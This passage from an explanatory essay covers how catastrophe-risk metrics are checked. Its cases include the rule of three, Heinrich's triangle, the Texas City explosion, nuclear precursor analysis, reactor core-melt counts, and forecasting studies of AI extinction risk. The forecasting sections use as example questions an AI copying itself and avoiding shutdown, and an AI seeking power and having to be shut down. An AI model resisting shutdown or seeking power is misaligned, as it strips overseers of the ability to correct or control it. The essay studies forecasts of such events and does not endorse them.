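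The stakes of the race also matter. Suppose the leader and its rival in the example agree to share the profits, so that each values the other's victory at 0.75 instead of 0.5. With the original technology, the rival no longer gains by overtaking at any level of precautions, so the leader can take all of them. With the technology that is 20% less dangerous, the leader can raise its precautions only to 0.95 before the rival gains by overtaking. The chance of disaster is then 4%, compared with 52% when the winner kept more of the profits.

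## Checking a metric when catastrophes are rare

Doctors can test a surrogate endpoint against thousands of deaths, and researchers could check a preparedness index against one pandemic, COVID-19. For most catastrophes, researchers must rely on weaker evidence, such as years without a catastrophe, smaller accidents, a handful of disasters, or forecasters' judgement.

### Quiet years

As in the calculation of a century's risk, a catastrophe with a constant yearly probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of staying absent for n years. To find the highest risk that a quiet record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

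(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, if no catastrophe has occurred in n years, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly risk is about 3/n. After 80 years without a catastrophe, the bound is 3.75%, or 3.7% without the approximation. This is a weak limit because it doesn't exclude a yearly risk of 3%, which would make a catastrophe more likely than not within 23 years.

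The rule is more useful for refuting high estimates than for confirming low ones. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance had been 10% in every year since, the odds of that record would be about 1 in 4,600. The record is consistent with estimates of both 1% and 0.01%. If a metric puts a risk at 0.1% a year, it would take 3,000 years without the event to exclude a higher risk.

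Engineers can accumulate enough years of observation by pooling records from similar structures. If a hundred dams stand for 30 years without failing, they provide 3,000 dam-years, which is enough to bound the average risk per dam at 0.1% a year. But the calculation assumes that dams fail independently, and one earthquake could break several of them. Pooling isn't possible for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe.

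The rule of three also fails for human extinction, because survivors cannot observe their own extinction. If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a 3.7% yearly risk of extinction, about 50 would still be inhabited after 80 years, and all 50 would have a record with no extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence such a record provides, but it is less than the rule implies.

### Minor injuries and major accidents

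Small accidents are common enough to count. The usual argument for counting them comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he published a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. These numbers form *Heinrich's triangle*, with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

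As with the leak count, this works only if small and large accidents share their causes. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, such as repeated slips on one wet floor. Whether a worker who slips bruises an elbow or breaks a hip is largely luck, and mopping the floor prevents both. (His original files are not available, so nobody can check the numbers.) The argument fails when the base of the triangle is mostly one kind of accident and the top is another.

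Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, 95 from slips and cuts and five from leaks of flammable material. Slips and cuts never cause explosions, but each leak has a 1 in 500 chance of causing one, so the yearly risk of an explosion is about 1%. A campaign that halves slips and cuts lowers the injury count by nearly half and leaves the risk of an explosion at 1%. A maintenance programme that halves the leaks lowers the injury count by 2.5% but halves the risk of an explosion.

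National figures also suggest that the triangle's ratio of non-fatal to fatal injuries is not constant. The official US rate of non-fatal workplace injuries and illnesses fell by about two-thirds between the early 1990s and 2019, while the rate of fatal injuries fell by only about a third. Employers may have become less willing to report minor injuries, which would explain part of the difference but would also be a reason to distrust the count of minor injuries.

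### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes petrol components. They overfilled a tower with liquid hydrocarbons, which overflowed into a vent stack that had no flare to burn them off. The liquid erupted from the top of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people, many of them in temporary trailers near the unit, and injured about 180.

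The US Chemical Safety Board found that the site's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. BP commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In its 2007 report, the panel distinguished *personal safety*, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. It found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety at its American refineries, and had taken falling rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. It added that other companies did the same.

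Earlier process failures at the plant were better warnings of the explosion than minor injuries were. According to the Safety Board, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events. They were much rarer than the injuries, but each involved some of the stages that led to the explosion.

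In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published a standard for process-safety indicators. It keeps the shape of Heinrich's triangle but builds it from related events. From top to bottom, the layers are large releases, smaller releases, events that required a safety system to activate, and lapses in routine work such as overdue inspections. Using related events makes it much more plausible that the layers share a cause. But the ratio between layers can still change, so a plant that halves its small releases can't assume it has halved its risk of an explosion.

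### Near misses on the same chain

The nuclear industry also missed a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the valve in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor had been running near full power. Operators again cut back the cooling, but they took more than two hours to isolate the valve, and part of the core melted.

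The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from events like the one at Davis-Besse. Analysts enter an event, such as a loss of power or the discovery of a broken pump, into a risk model of the plant as something that has happened. The model then calculates the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, called the *conditional core-damage probability*. An event is a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002 inspectors at the same plant discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC estimated the conditional probability at about 6 in 1,000.

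Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of how often cores will melt:

core-damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. In that time they have one event with a conditional probability of core damage of 1 in 100, five with 1 in 1,000 and fifty with 1 in 10,000. These probabilities add up to 0.02 over 1,000 reactor-years, so the estimated frequency of core damage is 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of core damage, could exclude only frequencies above about 1 in 330 per reactor-year.

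The extra precision comes from the model, which supplies the probability that the remaining barriers fail. If the model underestimates common-cause failures, the sum will be too low. Precursors therefore test only the part of the chain that happened.

Near misses can still refute a metric. Suppose a model puts core damage at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and implies that every such accident first reaches a point where the chance of core damage is 1 in 100. Near misses of that severity should then occur once in 1,000 reactor-years. If a fleet has ten in that time, something in the model is badly wrong, and regulators can discover this before a meltdown occurs.

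The method is weakest when one rare event takes a plant from normal operation to disaster, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Precursors to such a disaster may occur only in other countries. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. An analyst who counted only events at Japanese plants would have missed it.

### Counting core melts

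Core damage is one of the few catastrophic stages with both detailed calculations and some actual cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) assessed five American plants. For accidents that begin inside the plant, it estimated the chance of core damage at around 1 in 20,000 a year at Surry and Sequoyah, and around 1 in 250,000 at Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf. It estimated the frequency of accidents with external causes, such as earthquakes, for only two of the five.

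After Fukushima, the atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld and colleagues used a much simpler method. They counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in the about 14,500 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by 2011. That is one per 3,625 reactor-years, which they rounded to 1 in 5,000. They described this rate as 200 times the American regulator's 1990 estimate for meltdowns that escape containment.

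They left out Three Mile Island because they were interested in fallout, and the containment there held nearly all the radioactive material. Someone checking a core-damage metric should include it. The table shows how the answer depends on such choices. The last column gives a 95% interval, which assumes the accidents counted are independent.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident | 95% interval |
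|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 4 | 3,600 | 1,400 to 13,300 |
| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 5 | 2,900 | 1,200 to 8,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4,800 | 1,700 to 23,400 |
| All five, plus six partial melts in early reactors | 11 | 1,300 | 700 to 2,600 |

The NRC's limit is 1 in 10,000. Whether the world's reactors have done significantly worse than that depends on how the accidents are counted. The interval in the second row excludes the limit, but it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent when one tsunami caused them all. The interval in the third row corrects for this and includes the limit. In the fourth row, the limit is far outside the interval, but the added accidents include one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in types of reactor that hardly anyone would build today.

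Which reactors to include is just as contentious. The American calculations were for particular American plants, so an accident at a Soviet reactor with a different design and no comparable containment is poor evidence against them. American power reactors have had one large core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That record is compatible with any frequency from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 reactor-years. Counting only American reactors therefore leaves too little data to test the calculations.

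Defenders of the industry add that operators learned from each accident, so the early record overstates the current risk. This is probably true, but there hasn't yet been enough operating experience to confirm it. The world's reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another core melt. The chance of that would be about 19% if the true frequency were still 1 in 3,625 reactor-years, and about 55% if it were 1 in 10,000. The record since Fukushima therefore favours the lower frequency by only about three to one.

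The pooled record is better suited to estimating how often a core will melt somewhere in the world. Old reactors and unusual designs contribute to that total risk for as long as they run. The record gives reason to doubt that the world average has been anywhere near 1 in 100,000, but the owner of a particular plant can't use it to determine whether a new pump has made the plant safer.

### Conditional trees

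Some catastrophes, such as human extinction caused by AI, have never happened, so researchers have no accidents to count. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead tried to find out which earlier events would change people's forecasts. By this method, an intermediate metric is useful if learning its value would change a well-informed person's estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at short-range forecasting. They asked each person for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and then for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change that estimate. A *conditional tree* links these events, with a probability at each branch. The team turned the answers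 into 75 precise questions, such as whether AI developers will have to shut down an expensive system by 2050 because it is seeking power.

They scored a question by its *value of information*. Let U be the catastrophe and c the event in the question. Then

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D measures how far the new forecast is from the old one:

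D(a, b) = a × log(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

A question scores highly if both answers are reasonably likely and the forecast would change a lot depending on the answer. Dividing the score by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage of the maximum.

These percentages can look surprisingly low. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The question of whether this will happen scores only 2.1% of the maximum, even though few single events would change most people's forecasts so much.

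McCaslin and colleagues gave their most promising questions to eight superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause extinction, and to 11 experts, most of whom were worried about it. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
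| Developers shut down a costly AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| There is still no AI system that is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The Turing test question came from a forecasting website, where it was among the most popular questions about AI. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as popular ones from such websites. This suggests that the AI milestones people follow most closely have little bearing on their forecasts of extinction. The gap isn't surprising, since the websites don't choose questions to inform those forecasts.

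The ranking within the table is much less reliable. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a combination that scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven scored about 0.5% on average. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

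The forecasts were also unstable. Several months later, when the superforecasters considered combinations of four events, their average estimate of extinction had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, mainly because one forecaster had moved from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not say whether news about AI or thinking through the scenarios had caused the change. On average, the superforecasters said their estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as high if none did.

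### How far the best questions would close the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same approach to investigate a disagreement about AI risk. In the spring of 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

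The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The medians suggest why this is so little. The sceptics gave the event a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%. The concerned group gave the event a 25% chance, and their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be 25% if it happened and 22.8% if it didn't.

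Arithmetic also limits how much any near-term question can move a sceptic. Because a catastrophe can follow the event or occur without it,

P(U) ≥ P(c) × P(U|c)

A person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% therefore can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise that estimate to 1%. If the sceptics are right, nearly all the evidence they see will be unremarkable.

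Several popular indicators had no value for the median person in either group, meaning that person did not expect the outcomes to change their estimate. These indicators included faster American economic growth by 2030 and a government requirement to test AI models before release.

The groups may still have thought testing was useful. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a forecast would change if an event occurred, and most participants considered what else the event would imply about the world. A strict new law might reduce the danger but also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act, and the two effects on the forecast could cancel out. Forecasters therefore consider an event with a high value of information a good predictor, but it isn't necessarily a good target.

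Forecasters may also fail to change their minds as they said they would, and it will be years before most of their predictions can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that most of its questions will resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues plan to follow up on theirs from that year. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the best questions, together with the probability of extinction given each answer. A question can resolve early if the event happens, but otherwise it stays open until the deadline. Even then, people may disagree about the answer. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post said that some criteria for the self-copying question seemed far harder to meet than others, and was unsure which of them applied.

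### Do these probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from similar past events, as an insurer does with car crashes. But the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution are too different from the loss of control over a superintelligent machine to be used this way. A forecaster can also derive the probability from a theory. Physics makes this possible for asteroids by connecting the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and governments. The remaining option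 is to rely on the personal judgement of a forecaster with a good record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, a track record can't show whether a forecaster systematically overestimates rare dangers. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other raises anything below 1% to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better.

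That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation has the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question were about such events, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could build a test of that size from rare but recurring events, such as bank failures or large earthquakes in particular regions. The test would show who exaggerates small probabilities in general, but a forecaster who did well on it could still be wrong about AI, so the objection about the lack of similar events would remain.

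The spread of the forecasts supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, where participants had months to persuade each other, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median expert put it at 3%, according to Hadshar. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a high estimate among the experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, which would raise the estimates.

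Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are, or about whether superforecasters do well on technical subjects. To reward effort on questions that won't resolve for decades, the forecasting tournament scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, and some evidence suggests they are also more accurate over short periods. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply have known better.

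The Institute argues that forecasts can be useful without being accurate to a factor of ten. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that even modest improvements, confined to the next one to five years, would have enormous expected value because so many lives are at stake. Some decisions may also be the same across the range of estimates. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

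Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments need more than a hunch to restrict people's freedom, because the people affected are entitled to a better explanation. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose limits on AI development because they think limits are likely to increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work reasonably well if the risk is high. This is a good objection, and the case against relying on numerical estimates is stronger than the case for any particular policy without them.

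Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, as long as the questions are clear. The events in a conditional tree are often of this kind, so the dispute is mainly about the link from those events to extinction. It should be possible to score the nearer forecasts by the end of 2030. If evaluators have found an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown by then, that will favour the concerned group's median forecast over the sceptics' by 25 to 1. If they haven't, that will favour the sceptics' by only about 1.3 to 1, although the other questions will add to the evidence. The Institute leaves open how far success on those questions should increase trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.
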